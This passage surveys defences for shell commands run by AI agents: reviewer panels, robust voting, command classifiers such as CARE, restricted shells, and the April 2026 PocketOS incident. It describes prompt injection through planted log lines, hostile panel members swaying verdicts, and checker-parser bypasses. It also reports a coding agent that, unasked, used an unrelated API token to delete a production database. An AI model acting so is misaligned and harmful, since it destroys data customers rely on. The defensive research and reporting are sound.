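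3. A fixed algorithm selects the reviewers: two, four or seven, depending on the score. They differ in underlying model and in role, for instance security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer. No pair may exceed a limit on correlated errors, which tightens as the score rises.
4. Each reviewer works in a sealed container with a read-only snapshot of the relevant parts of the system. It can reach its language model but nothing else on the network. It approves or rejects, gives a reason and signs its vote.
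5. The control plane adds up the weighted approvals and looks for vetoes.
6. The execution gate verifies the signatures, repeats the selection to make sure that nobody substituted other reviewers, and checks that the votes belong to this contract and this evidence. Only then does it make the change.

The consequence score comes from two formulas:

R_base = max(B × P, γI, λD)

R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU)

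B is the share of the system that the change affects, P the privilege it needs, I how irreversible it is, and D how sensitive the data is. U is uncertainty, which rises when the evidence is short, stale or incomplete. All five variables lie between 0 and 1, as do γ, λ and η, which the operator sets. Because the formula takes the maximum, one severe danger is enough for a high score.

With invented values, this is how it would work on the web server. Restarting nginx might have B = 0.5 and P = 0.4, with nothing irreversible and no sensitive data, so R_base = 0.2. With fresh evidence, R is also 0.2. If the disk reading is an hour old, so that U = 0.5, and η = 0.5, then R = 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4, double the score on fresh evidence. Deleting logs without a backup has I = 1, so with γ = 0.8 it scores 0.80 on fresh evidence and 0.85 on stale evidence.

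A change passes if Σ wᵢcᵢ over the approving reviewers is at least τ(R), a threshold that rises with the score R. The weight wᵢ is the reviewer's authority in the relevant field, and cᵢ estimates how reliable its vote is. The control plane calculates cᵢ from factors such as the reviewer's past record and the quality of the evidence, so a model's stated certainty alone can't give its vote more weight. A reviewer in a critical role can also veto the change if its rejection has a high enough cᵢ.

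Every approval records the current value of a counter, which goes up each time the control plane changes the system. If the counter goes up again before the approval is used, the approval expires. This protects against votes based on an outdated state of the system, but apparently only when the control plane made the change. A disk filling up on its own would not advance the counter.

He and Yu prove that no change can bypass the required votes if the gate works and its keys are secure. The proof doesn't cover whether the votes are right, so they rely on an experiment for that.

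### How well the varied panel did

For the experiment, He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates. The scenarios covered Kubernetes (software that runs services across many machines), databases, and access and network rules. They used 100 to calibrate the reviewers and tested on the other 400, of which 250 were safe, 120 unsafe and 30 ambiguous. The main results exclude the ambiguous ones. They ran each of the remaining 370 scenarios with five random seeds, for a total of 1,850 trials.

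| Method | Unsafe changes approved (95% interval) | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Static policy | 34.7% (30.5–38.9) | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing itself | 18.5% (15.7–21.6) | 8.7% |
| Panel of one model family | 21.0% (17.8–24.5) | 6.8% |
| Varied panel | 0.3% (0.0–0.8) | 3.1% |

The static policy applied fixed rules, such as blocking the deletion of a storage volume that had no backup tag, and could not take the agent's evidence into account. The varied panel approved unsafe changes in about two of 600 trials and rejected fewer safe changes than the single agent. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds with two reviewers to 4.12 seconds with seven, and a review by seven cost about eight cents.

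The panel of one model family was no better than the single agent, since the two intervals overlap. Correlated errors would produce this result, but so might weaker models. Every member of that panel was a compact, fast model, while the varied panel could also draw on two frontier models and a model specialised in code. Comparing the two panels therefore does not separate the effect of variety from that of model strength.

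He and Yu also removed one feature of the varied panel at a time, in what they call preliminary tests. The panel approved 6.9% of unsafe changes without the diversity requirement, 3.7% without vetoes, and 2.1% without confidence weighting. With generic roles instead of specialised ones, it approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. The specialised instructions seem to have mattered a great deal, perhaps because a reviewer told to protect the last backup looks for it.

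Simple majority voting does not explain the whole improvement. A majority vote of seven independent reviewers, each with the single agent's error rate, would still approve 2.5% of unsafe changes. Since the rate fell to 0.3%, the reviewers must have been better than the single agent, or the veto and the weights must have accounted for much of the improvement. He and Yu did not test one strong outside reviewer with specialised instructions, so it is unclear how much the other votes added.

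Their stress test points the same way. They resampled the recorded votes so that errors had a chosen correlation:

| Correlation imposed | Varied panel, unsafe approved | One-family panel, unsafe approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

Even at the same correlation, the varied panel did much better than the one-family panel, so independence can't be its only advantage. Its 8.4% under full correlation is still far worse than 0.3%, but different error rates among the reviewers probably keep it from being higher. In a simulation of this kind, the weakest reviewer fails on everything the strongest does and more, but the strongest can still reject what it would have rejected alone.

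The researchers built the system, wrote the scenarios and defined the labels, so an independent test might give a less favourable result. The templates may also miss unusual combinations of faults that occur on real machines, and a real server would produce many cases like the 30 ambiguous ones. The most important limit for a shell panel is that the reviewers judged bounded contracts with declared operations. A free-form shell command can combine several operations in one line without declaring them, so the reviewers would first have to work out what it does.

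### False evidence and planted instructions

Using different models does little to protect against errors in their shared input. If the harness cuts off the log just before the line that explains nginx's failure, none of the five models receives that line. A broken disk sensor, an outdated reading or a misleading directory name also affects all five.

The remedy is to vary the evidence as well as the models. Reviewers in Semantic Quorum Assurance get a snapshot from the control plane, so they do not rely only on what the proposing agent reported. On the web server, one member could check disk use and another the service's journal, or the harness could repeat a decisive measurement by another method. This helps only if the measurements can fail in different ways.

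Someone can also corrupt the evidence on purpose. By default, nginx logs the address each visitor requests, so a stranger can write text into the log by including it in the address of a requested page. That text could be an instruction to delete old logs. If the harness puts the latest log lines into every model's input, a single request can deliver the instruction to the whole panel. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a model was only meant to read. It can work because a model receives its orders and its data as one stream of text.

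A panel of five copies of one model offers little protection against planted instructions, because an instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Using different models makes the attack harder, and Semantic Quorum Assurance relies partly on that. It also converts inputs into typed fields and marks off untrusted text. He and Yu did not measure how often planted instructions get past these defences, and they list them as a remaining risk.

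The approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a system for coding agents, is closer to a shell panel because it reads raw shell commands, although it is a single model. It is instructed to treat the command, files and tool outputs as evidence and not to follow any instructions in them. That is sensible, but the model still has to follow its own instructions while ignoring any in the text it reviews.

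A more dependable defence against planted text is to keep it away from some of the reviewers. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of models that check the actions of security-testing agents, defines the injection surface as the fraction of a judge's input that an attacker may control. A judge that sees only the operator's policy and the proposed action has a small surface, and one that reads the full history of tool outputs has a large one. In a panel of five, two members could receive only the policy and the proposed command, so a planted log line could reach them only through the command itself. Without the logs, they would judge poorly whether nginx needs a restart, but they could still refuse a deletion that the policy forbids.

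### Faulty and hostile members

A planted instruction, a compromised model service, or tampered software between the model and the harness can turn an honest reviewer into a hostile one. It then matters how much damage that reviewer can do to the rest of the group.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, studied this on mathematical and common-sense questions. They compared two ways for models to learn from one another. In one, each model reports how confident it is, and the others trust confident answers more. In the other, Self-Anchored Consensus, each model ignores reported confidence and works as follows:

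1. It writes an answer and scores it from 0 to 1.
2. It receives the other models' answers and scores them itself.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to a fixed number F.
4. It reconsiders its own answer in the light of the rest, and the process repeats for six rounds.

In one test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked on problems from a mathematics competition alongside three hostile members, which submitted poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. Before any discussion, the honest copies were right every time. After a discussion in which members reported their confidence, the honest copies' accuracy fell to 10%. With Self-Anchored Consensus, it was 93%.

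Relying on reported confidence is clearly dangerous if a member may lie, and that includes the confidence-weighted vote on nginx. In the same test, discussion also made the results worse. Four of the seven members had the right answer at the start, so a majority vote without discussion would have been right on every problem, and even the robust method did worse than that. Discussion helped in other tests, particularly where some honest members were weak and could learn from stronger ones.

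Lee and colleagues tested groups of seven or nine models against one kind of attack, using questions with checkable answers. None of the models used tools. The method also depends on each model being able to recognise a good answer, and a model that confidently misunderstands a shell command may discard correct objections.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which one group of models answers a question and a second group rates every answer on five criteria. The system combines the ratings with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The more extreme a rating is, the further it moves an average, but any one rating has only a limited effect on a geometric median.

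In one example, Jo and Park added a growing number of hostile evaluators to eight honest ones. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a hostile answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators but chose the hostile answer with seven, although the honest evaluators were still in the majority. The honest evaluators had not agreed closely among themselves, and some of the honest models' answers had dropped below the hostile one before the seventh hostile evaluator was added. So even a robust rule depends on honest members judging well.

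Small details of a voting rule can also let hostile members change the verdict. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in their own protocol, which issues signed certificates for a panel's verdict on a claim. Five honest members voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "supported". Two hostile members then created a tie by voting "supported", and the published tie-break favoured that verdict, so it received a valid certificate. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a margin of at least one vote.

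Xu and colleagues' protocol could certify that members agreed on their reasons as well as on the verdict. This made the record more informative, but they prove that it makes the system no safer than a certified majority with the same guarantees. In their measurements, it also did not stop members from inserting poisoned evidence.

### Approving one command or choosing among several

Semantic Quorum Assurance and Jo and Park's design fail in different ways. Reviewers in the first approve or reject a single proposal, while evaluators in the second compare several answers and pick the best.

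A panel that votes on a single proposal can approve a mediocre one. Suppose nine models each prepare an answer, and each approves the leader's answer if it is at least as good as its own. The fifth-best answer would pass with five votes, although four better ones were available. In Jo and Park's test on 100 exam questions, picking the top-rated answer gave 71 correct. They did not run votes on a leader's proposal, but estimated that a two-thirds vote would give 64 correct and a majority vote 50. These estimates are close to a worst case because they assume that the leader's answer always has about the lowest rank that can still pass.

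A panel that chooses among several proposals can pick the best of several bad commands, because it compares them with each other without checking whether any of them should run. If the options are to restart nginx, delete this month's logs or delete all the logs, the panel will probably choose the restart, even if its only effect would be to disconnect visitors nginx is still serving. A longer list doesn't solve this, and it gives the panel more chances to overrate a command whose danger it cannot detect.

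One group of models can compare the candidates and pick a command, and then reviewers that took no part in the comparison can decide whether it may run. Seeing the rejected candidates could help the reviewers, since a reversible alternative is a good reason to refuse a deletion.

An agent that keeps trying after a refusal is more likely to get an unsafe command approved. If a reviewer approves 18.5% of unsafe commands and judges each one independently, an agent that submits five different unsafe commands has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. If three independent reviewers with that same error rate must all approve, the chance falls to about 3%. The system in *Shall We Approve?* gives the agent the reason for a refusal and tells it to find a safer alternative, not to try the same operation in another form. The harness could also count refusals and call in a person after the second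 or third.

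## Which commands only observe a machine, and can software tell beforehand?

An operator may want to let a panel read the web server freely and restrict only the commands that change it. The execution gate then has to classify every command as one or the other before it runs. This is hard because shell syntax doesn't mark which commands change the machine, and the same program can often do either.

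### Judging a command by its effect

A list of safe program names would let through some harmful commands, because the same program can observe a machine or change it depending on its arguments. `systemctl status nginx` reports on the web server, but `systemctl restart nginx` interrupts it. `find /var/log -name "*.gz"` lists compressed logs, but adding `-delete` at the end removes them. `sed` prints an edited copy of a file, but with the option `-i` it rewrites the original.

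The order of the words in a command can also matter. `find` works through its tests and actions from left to right, so `find /var/log -delete -name "*.gz"` deletes everything it can under `/var/log`, whatever the file names. With `-name "*.gz"` before `-delete`, it deletes only compressed logs. A check that only looks for certain words can't distinguish the two commands.

Even a command that only observes a machine changes it slightly, because it starts a process and uses some memory. These changes rarely affect the machine's other work, so it is reasonable to ignore them. But some commands that seem only to read data have effects that matter. Reading data from a pipe between two programs removes it, so the program that should have received it never does. A web request sent with `curl` may seem only to fetch data but start a job on another machine.

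Commands fall roughly into four classes:

| Effect | On the web server | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads state | `df -h /var`, `systemctl status nginx` | Nothing to undo |
| Changes state reversibly | Renaming a configuration file, `systemctl restart nginx` | Restore the name; start the service again |
| Changes state irreversibly | Deleting old logs without a backup | Impossible |
| Changes who may do what | `chmod 666 /etc/nginx/nginx.conf`, which lets every account on the machine rewrite the server's configuration | Reset the permission, though someone may already have used it |

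Permission changes are a separate class because they alter what later commands can do. One command can reset a file's permissions, but it won't remove anything another account wrote to the file in the meantime.

A command's class also depends on the host. If someone has saved a broken configuration file while nginx is still running on the old one, `systemctl restart nginx` would stop a working server that could not start again. Software can't determine this from the command's text alone.

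If a line contains several commands, the whole line should be classified by its most serious command. For example, a line with three read commands and one delete command counts as a deletion. This matters because agents often combine commands.

### What a reading can cost

A command that changes nothing can still do harm, most obviously by exposing secrets. A configuration file may hold a database password, and nginx's log holds visitors' IP addresses. If an outside company runs the model, printing such a file sends its contents to that company. Using a panel of models from several companies may reduce shared errors, but it sends the contents to all of those companies.

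A harness can keep some secrets out of reach. *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)*, documentation from the monitoring software company Datadog, describes a deliberately limited shell with two such measures. The shell starts with no environment variables, which programs often use to store passwords. Its version of `ps` lists processes without reading their arguments, which can also contain passwords.

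However, hiding too much can stop ordinary work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn largely from building one desktop harness, describes a change that hid credential files by name as well as by location. The change passed a security review but stopped agents from reading settings files that their projects needed.

Commands that only read also put load on the machine. `df` reads totals that the file system already keeps, while `du` visits every file under a directory to add up the sizes. With millions of small files, `du` competes with nginx for the disk. `sort` writes temporary files when its input is large, which could fill the disk if it is already 96% full. Some commands never finish, such as `tail -f`, which keeps waiting for new lines. Datadog blocks that option and lets one command insert at most 1 MiB of output into another.

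A reading can also go out of date before the panel uses it. `ps` may show that process 4312 is using all the memory. By the time the panel votes to stop it, that process may have ended and the kernel may have given its number to another program. The harness should check that the number still belongs to the same program just before it runs the command.

A command that only reads can still bring hostile text into the models' input. If a stranger plants an instruction in nginx's log, it has no effect on the panel until someone or the harness itself runs `tail` on the log. The most dangerous step in such an attack may therefore look like a routine observation. Joshi recommends marking outside text as data, but leaves open whether this changes how models respond to instructions in the text.

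### Why a read-only file system is not enough

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows why making the file system read-only for an agent, instead of sorting its commands, leaves gaps. The paper examines 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI) by outcome rather than by tool. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working directory, and identifies the smallest group of participants, human or model, that could bring about each one. This shows whether a restriction prevents an outcome or only blocks one way of causing it.

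In one Codex configuration, a model called Guardian reviews some of the main agent's requests and can run commands itself with the file system set to read-only. Chen and colleagues found that Guardian could still bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes alone. Of these, 104 were ordinary reads, and 27 involved the state of a shell, a terminal, or other things outside ordinary file access. The other three were one read of login records and two operations that relied on administrator privileges the process already had.

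Most of the 27 are minor. Eighteen affect only a running shell, and six affect a terminal. In one more serious case, Guardian had access to an open database connection with changes still waiting for confirmation, and it cancelled those changes. It did this through a request to the database server, so the read-only setting did not apply.

Many changes on a Linux machine are made by one process at the request of another. For example, `systemctl restart nginx` sends a request to the service manager, which restarts nginx. If the account has permission to make that request, read-only files do not prevent the restart.

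A mode's name can mislead in the same way. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's built-in file editing but still lets it use the shell. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes fell from 552 to 76. In Codex, moving from approval to full access added only two outcomes, but the share that the main agent could reach alone rose from 53% to 100%.

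These figures describe what particular versions of the products made possible, not how often an agent would do these things. All 599 outcomes also count equally, whether they change a terminal's colour or delete a directory. Even so, an operator who wants a read-only panel has to restrict processes, services and network connections as well as files.

### Reading a command before it runs

The other approach is to work out each command's effect from its text. Suppose a panel member proposes this line:

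`df -h /var; find /var/log -name "*.gz" -mtime +30 -print -delete > /tmp/deleted.txt`

A classifier could go through it like this:

1. Split the line where the shell would. The semicolon separates two commands, but a semicolon inside quotation marks would not.
2. Find the program in each part. Here they are `df` and `find`. Some programs, such as `sudo` and `timeout`, run another program named later in the line, so the classifier has to look past them.
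3. Read the options and arguments using a table for that program. For `df`, `-h` only changes how the sizes look. For `find`, `-mtime +30` selects older files, `-print` lists them and `-delete` removes them.
4. Read the redirections. The `>` creates `/tmp/deleted.txt`, or empties it if it already exists, before `find` even starts.
5. Assign a class to each part and give the whole line the most serious one. The first part reads the disk. The second deletes files, so the line counts as irreversible unless the operator knows of a backup.
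6. If any piece is unreadable, mark the line as unknown.

The gate should treat an unknown line as state-changing. Many harmless lines will be classed as unknown. For example, `python3 check.py` may only print a number, but the line doesn't contain the program's instructions. The classifier could read the file, but a script can choose its actions while it runs. A program's name can also be stored in a variable, or a local setting can make `df` run something other than the usual `df`.

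Wildcards cause a related problem. `rm /var/log/*.old` deletes whatever files match when it runs, and that set may have grown since the panel voted. A classifier can still recognise the line as a deletion, but it can't determine exactly which files the command will delete.

### How CARE scores shell commands

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested *CARE*, a classifier that checks each shell command from an agent and allows it, denies it or marks it as doubtful. It receives the command and some information about file paths, but not the conversation that produced the command. It puts the command into a standard form, undoing some common disguises, then parses it without running it.

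CARE assigns the main program in the command to one of nine risk classes, each with a base score:

| Class | Base score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` |
| Local write | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir`, `tar` |
| Network fetch | 0.40 | `curl`, `wget`, `rsync`, `scp` |
| Execution chain | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval`, `source` |
| Sensitive write | 0.70 | writes to `/etc/` or `/boot/` |
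| Privilege or permission | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod`, `chown` |
| Persistence | 0.80 | `crontab`, `systemctl`, `at` |
| Resource abuse | 0.85 | programs that copy themselves without end |
| Destructive | 1.00 | `rm -rf /`, `mkfs`, `shred` |

"Persistence" covers ways of making something run again later, which attackers use to stay on a machine. CARE gives a score of 0.35 to any program not on its list of about 250. Risky options can raise a score but not lower it. CARE also has special rules for a few programs with both safe and dangerous uses, including `find` and `sed`.

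The total score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

Each of the four parts is scored from 0 to 1. The path score depends on where the command acts. Reading a system file under `/etc` scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70. Reading or writing a private login key scores 0.85, since reading it is already harmful. The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known kinds of attack. Rules based on MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques carry the most weight, and those the researchers wrote without such a source carry the least. The structure score covers risky constructions, such as feeding text straight into an interpreter.

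CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or higher. Between those thresholds, it denies a command outright if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected path. It sends the rest to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, along with the score and the rules that matched. The model must answer "safe" or "dangerous" and is instructed to choose "dangerous" when unsure.

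The model allowed a command that copied a folder to another server with `rsync`, which scored 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for automatic denial. But it denied a command that scored only 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, which arranged for code to run when the shell closed.

These scores measure danger rather than whether a command changes anything. Moving a file within the working directory scores 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, so CARE allows it although it changes state. `systemctl restart nginx` scores 0.24, and CARE denies commands in the persistence class with a base score this high without asking the model. `systemctl status nginx` appears to get the same score and the same denial, because the published special rules do not cover `systemctl`. If the software follows the published tables, CARE would stop the panel from checking on its web server. An operator who noticed the problem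 could add a rule to fix it.

### How well CARE worked

The main test had 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 were safe. Of the dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of simulated attacks; 71 came from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code; and 12 were well-known attacks that Liu and colleagues added. Of the safe commands, 299 came from NL2Bash, a collection of commands paired with descriptions, and 30 came from everyday development work. The researchers used another 1,313 commands for tuning, and did not divide commands made from the same template between tuning and testing.

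They compared CARE with no guard and with nine other guards. Three used fixed rules, and two of those approximated published designs. Three were safety classifiers from IBM, Meta and OpenAI that were not built for shell commands. The last three sent every command to Qwen3-Coder-30B, each with different instructions.

| Guard | Type | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Mean time |
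|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | fixed rules | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| ClawGuardSim | fixed rules | 24.6% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer | fixed rules | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | safety classifier | 30.0% | 1.8% | 459.9 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | safety classifier | 39.6% | 1.2% | 50.2 ms |
| Granite Guardian | safety classifier | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | general model | 58.2% | 7.6% | 95.2 ms |
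| PromptOnly | general model | 63.2% | 17.0% | 48.0 ms |
| LLMJudge | general model | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| CARE, rules only | fixed rules | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE, with model | mostly fixed rules | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

Only Granite Guardian blocked more dangerous commands than CARE, and it also blocked nearly half of the safe ones. CARE's rules marked 117 commands as doubtful and settled 94 of those without the model. The other 23 went to the model, which released three, all harmless `rsync` transfers. This cut false alarms from six to three, but a change of three commands could easily be chance.

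CARE still missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. If 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, out of 10,000 commands it would miss 24 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 90 safe ones. CARE may be a useful extra check, but passing it is a weak basis for running a command on a live server.

Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection with the rules alone from 75.9% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms to 23.1%. Much of this jump probably comes from programs missing from CARE's lists. An unlisted program with no other risk signs scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so CARE allows it at the normal threshold but flags it at the lower one. Per 10,000 commands, the lower setting would miss about 3 dangerous ones instead of 24, but it would stop nearly 2,300 safe ones. If the gate only asks for another vote or a person's opinion instead of refusing the command, an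 operator may be able to accept more false alarms on a live server than a programmer would during ordinary work.

CARE did less well on unfamiliar commands. Liu and colleagues tested it on three more collections of dangerous commands, each mixed with an equal number of safe ones. CARE wrongly flagged between 8% and 13% of the safe commands, partly because the researchers had deliberately included some that looked dangerous. It detected 90.8% of 250 disguised commands, while the general model that checked every command detected 98.4%.

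Another test used 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote in response to requests for attacks. When researchers ran them in isolated containers without a guard, 74.8% succeeded. CARE's rules alone reduced this to 37.3%. Adding the same model as a judge raised it to 52.5%, because the model released many commands that the rules had marked as doubtful. On this evidence, an operator worried about attacks would do better to use the rules alone, although a judge that had not also written the attacks might have been stricter.

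CARE rarely interfered with ordinary work. On 300 everyday tasks, an agent solved 57.3% without a guard and 57.0% with CARE, which blocked one command. When the agent had up to five turns, it solved 65.3% with or without CARE.

### The same command in different shells

Linux machines use several shells, and their rules differ slightly. Liu and colleagues took 65 dangerous commands written for Bash and wrapped them as commands for three others:

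| | Bash | zsh | dash | BusyBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands detected | 89% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Commands CARE could not parse | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For each of the other shells, seven decisions differed from those for Bash. Liu and colleagues explain that CARE denies any command it can't parse if the command contains a high-risk word, so the 11% should not get past it. But denied commands should count as detected, and the 89% and 11% add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that denied commands were not counted that way.

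The test is also weak evidence about how CARE handles differences between shells, because CARE removes the wrapper before it parses the command and so was mostly parsing Bash again. A better test would use commands that two shells interpret differently. It would also include safe commands, because this test can't show whether false alarms change.

### When the checker and the shell disagree

A checker can parse a command correctly by its own rules and still misjudge what the shell will do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had this problem in its check for read-only commands before version 1.0.93. According to Liu and colleagues, some ways of writing a command could get past the check, and exploiting this reliably required an attacker's text in the model's input.

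Joshi proposes a much stricter standard than a good detection rate. In any mode that asks for approval, a command may run without asking only if the checker interprets every character exactly as every supported shell would. Every other command goes to a person for approval, and Joshi accepts that this person will see more harmless requests.

The proposal uses two separate readers. One checks for reasons to refuse a command and interprets it broadly, to catch anything that might be dangerous. The other decides whether the command may run, and accepts only a small set of forms that it can fully parse. A single reader can't do both jobs well. Joshi describes a case in which developers wrote a reader to find a command's name and later relied on it to approve commands. Where it split the words differently from the shell, it could approve one command while the shell ran another.

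To test the strict reader, a developer takes each approved form and inserts unusual characters at every boundary between words. The software must ask before running any of the altered commands. Joshi recommends repeating this test whenever someone adds an approved form.

Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, failed the rule on reading commands in a self-assessment against 30 requirements. It met 11 requirements and failed 14, and the other 5 went untested. The assessment gives no details of the security failures. It covers only one harness and was done by its builder, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests the rule is hard to follow even for someone who has written it down and tested for it.

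Even an exact parse of the command line can miss instructions that come from elsewhere. `git status` normally reports which files have changed, but a repository's configuration can make it start another program. Joshi therefore treats it as read-only only after several checks on the repository and its surrounding directories. A command that opens a text viewer can also let its user start further commands that never pass through the checker.

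A classifier that looks at one command at a time can also miss danger spread over several commands. For example, downloading a file, making it executable and running it may each look acceptable. Liu and colleagues state that CARE is not meant to catch such sequences. A model that acts as the judge can still be manipulated by planted instructions.

### A shell that offers only observation commands

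A harness can avoid much of this by giving the panel a shell with no commands for changing the machine. Datadog takes this approach with rshell, which AI systems can use to examine hosts that run Datadog's monitoring software. Rshell accepts familiar shell syntax, including pipes, conditions and loops, but never starts Bash or any other ordinary shell. Its developers rewrote about forty commands in the programming language Go, and by default rshell cannot run any other program on the host.

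The rewritten commands leave out the dangerous options. `find` has no `-delete`, `sed` cannot edit a file in place and `sort` cannot save its output to a file. `find` and `xargs` can start other commands, but only those that rshell provides. Output can go to `/dev/null`, which discards it, but not to a file. Datadog also limits which directories the commands can read and can switch off a single command remotely if someone finds a flaw.

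This largely prevents the checker and the shell from interpreting a line differently, because the same program interprets the line and runs it. Even if rshell misreads a command, it has no built-in way to delete a file. This guarantee depends on the forty commands having no serious bugs, and the description is Datadog's own and comes without an independent test.

On the web server, a panel could use rshell to run `df`, look for large logs with `find` and read nginx's error log, if the log's directory is on the allowed list. It could also use `lsof` to look for deleted files that a program still has open. These files take up disk space until the program closes them, which may be why `df` still shows 96% after a deletion.

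The panel could not run `systemctl status nginx`, however, because `systemctl` is not among the listed commands. Neither is `journalctl`, which reads the system's journal. The panel also couldn't run nginx's configuration test. If the explanation is in the output of one of these commands, the panel has to work it out indirectly or ask for help until someone adds a suitable command.

Observing a machine through rshell still carries other risks. Secrets in allowed files can reach the model, as can instructions that a stranger has planted in a log. Searching a very large directory still puts load on the disk. The allowed list reduces these problems only if the operator chooses the directories carefully.

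A service can enforce the same restriction itself. In Kubernetes, for example, an administrator can give an account permission only to get, list and watch resources. The server then rejects changes no matter how the panel writes the command. The account can still read stored passwords if its permissions cover them. Joshi also warns that a cluster tool's configuration can name a program that runs even when the tool is only reading.

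Neither design can restart nginx or free disk space, so once the panel has found the cause, the repair has to go through a route that allows changes.

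## How have commands run by models caused damage?

In one of the best-documented cases of damage by a model's command, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database in April 2026 while working on something else. The database held the live data that the company's customers depended on. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept the database with a cloud hosting company called Railway.

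### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent belonged to Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
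2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
3. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage much like a disk. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
4. It searched for an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to Railway's programming interface (API). It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
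5. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Railway asked for no confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

The destructive step was an API call that the agent sent from a shell using `curl`. The damage happened on Railway's systems, not on the host, so a checker that reads shell commands could easily miss it. By its published tables, CARE would score an ordinary `curl` command at 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 and allow it, unless one of its other rules detected something suspicious. One agent chose the call, without a panel.

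Railway confirms the main events in its own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab reproduces the same deletion request and agrees that the API carried it out immediately. Deletions made through Railway's website, however, could be undone for 48 hours.

The two accounts differ on how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane complains that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project that a customer can restrict to one environment, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. The token in this case covered the whole account. A narrower one might not have helped, because a token for managing production domains may need access to production, and project tokens apparently don't restrict which operations their holder can perform.

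They also differ about the backups. The *Backups* page of Railway's manual lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" as a limitation. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Either way, Crane could not restore them himself. He went back to a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

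Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also reports that the customer got everything back, but doesn't explain which copy Railway used. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

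Press accounts of the incident vary. *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database*, a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, first describes the task as routine database maintenance and later as a task in staging. It also disputes Crane's view that the API should have asked for confirmation, arguing that APIs exist for automation, so a customer who wants a person to confirm deletions has to build that step. I find this only partly convincing, because Railway already gave website users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and it extended the same delay to the API within days.

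### The agent's "confession"

Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume, and had broken every rule it had been given. Crane presented this answer as an admission on the record, and many headlines did the same.

A model asked to explain a disaster generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, much as it generates any other text, so the answer isn't evidence of the model's reasons. Parts of the answer can be checked against the session log, such as whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it, but the log can't confirm that the agent "guessed". Futurism warns that Crane's story relies heavily on the agent's answer, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises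 similar caution. The log is better evidence, and ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* reports that Crane later went through it on screen in a recorded interview.

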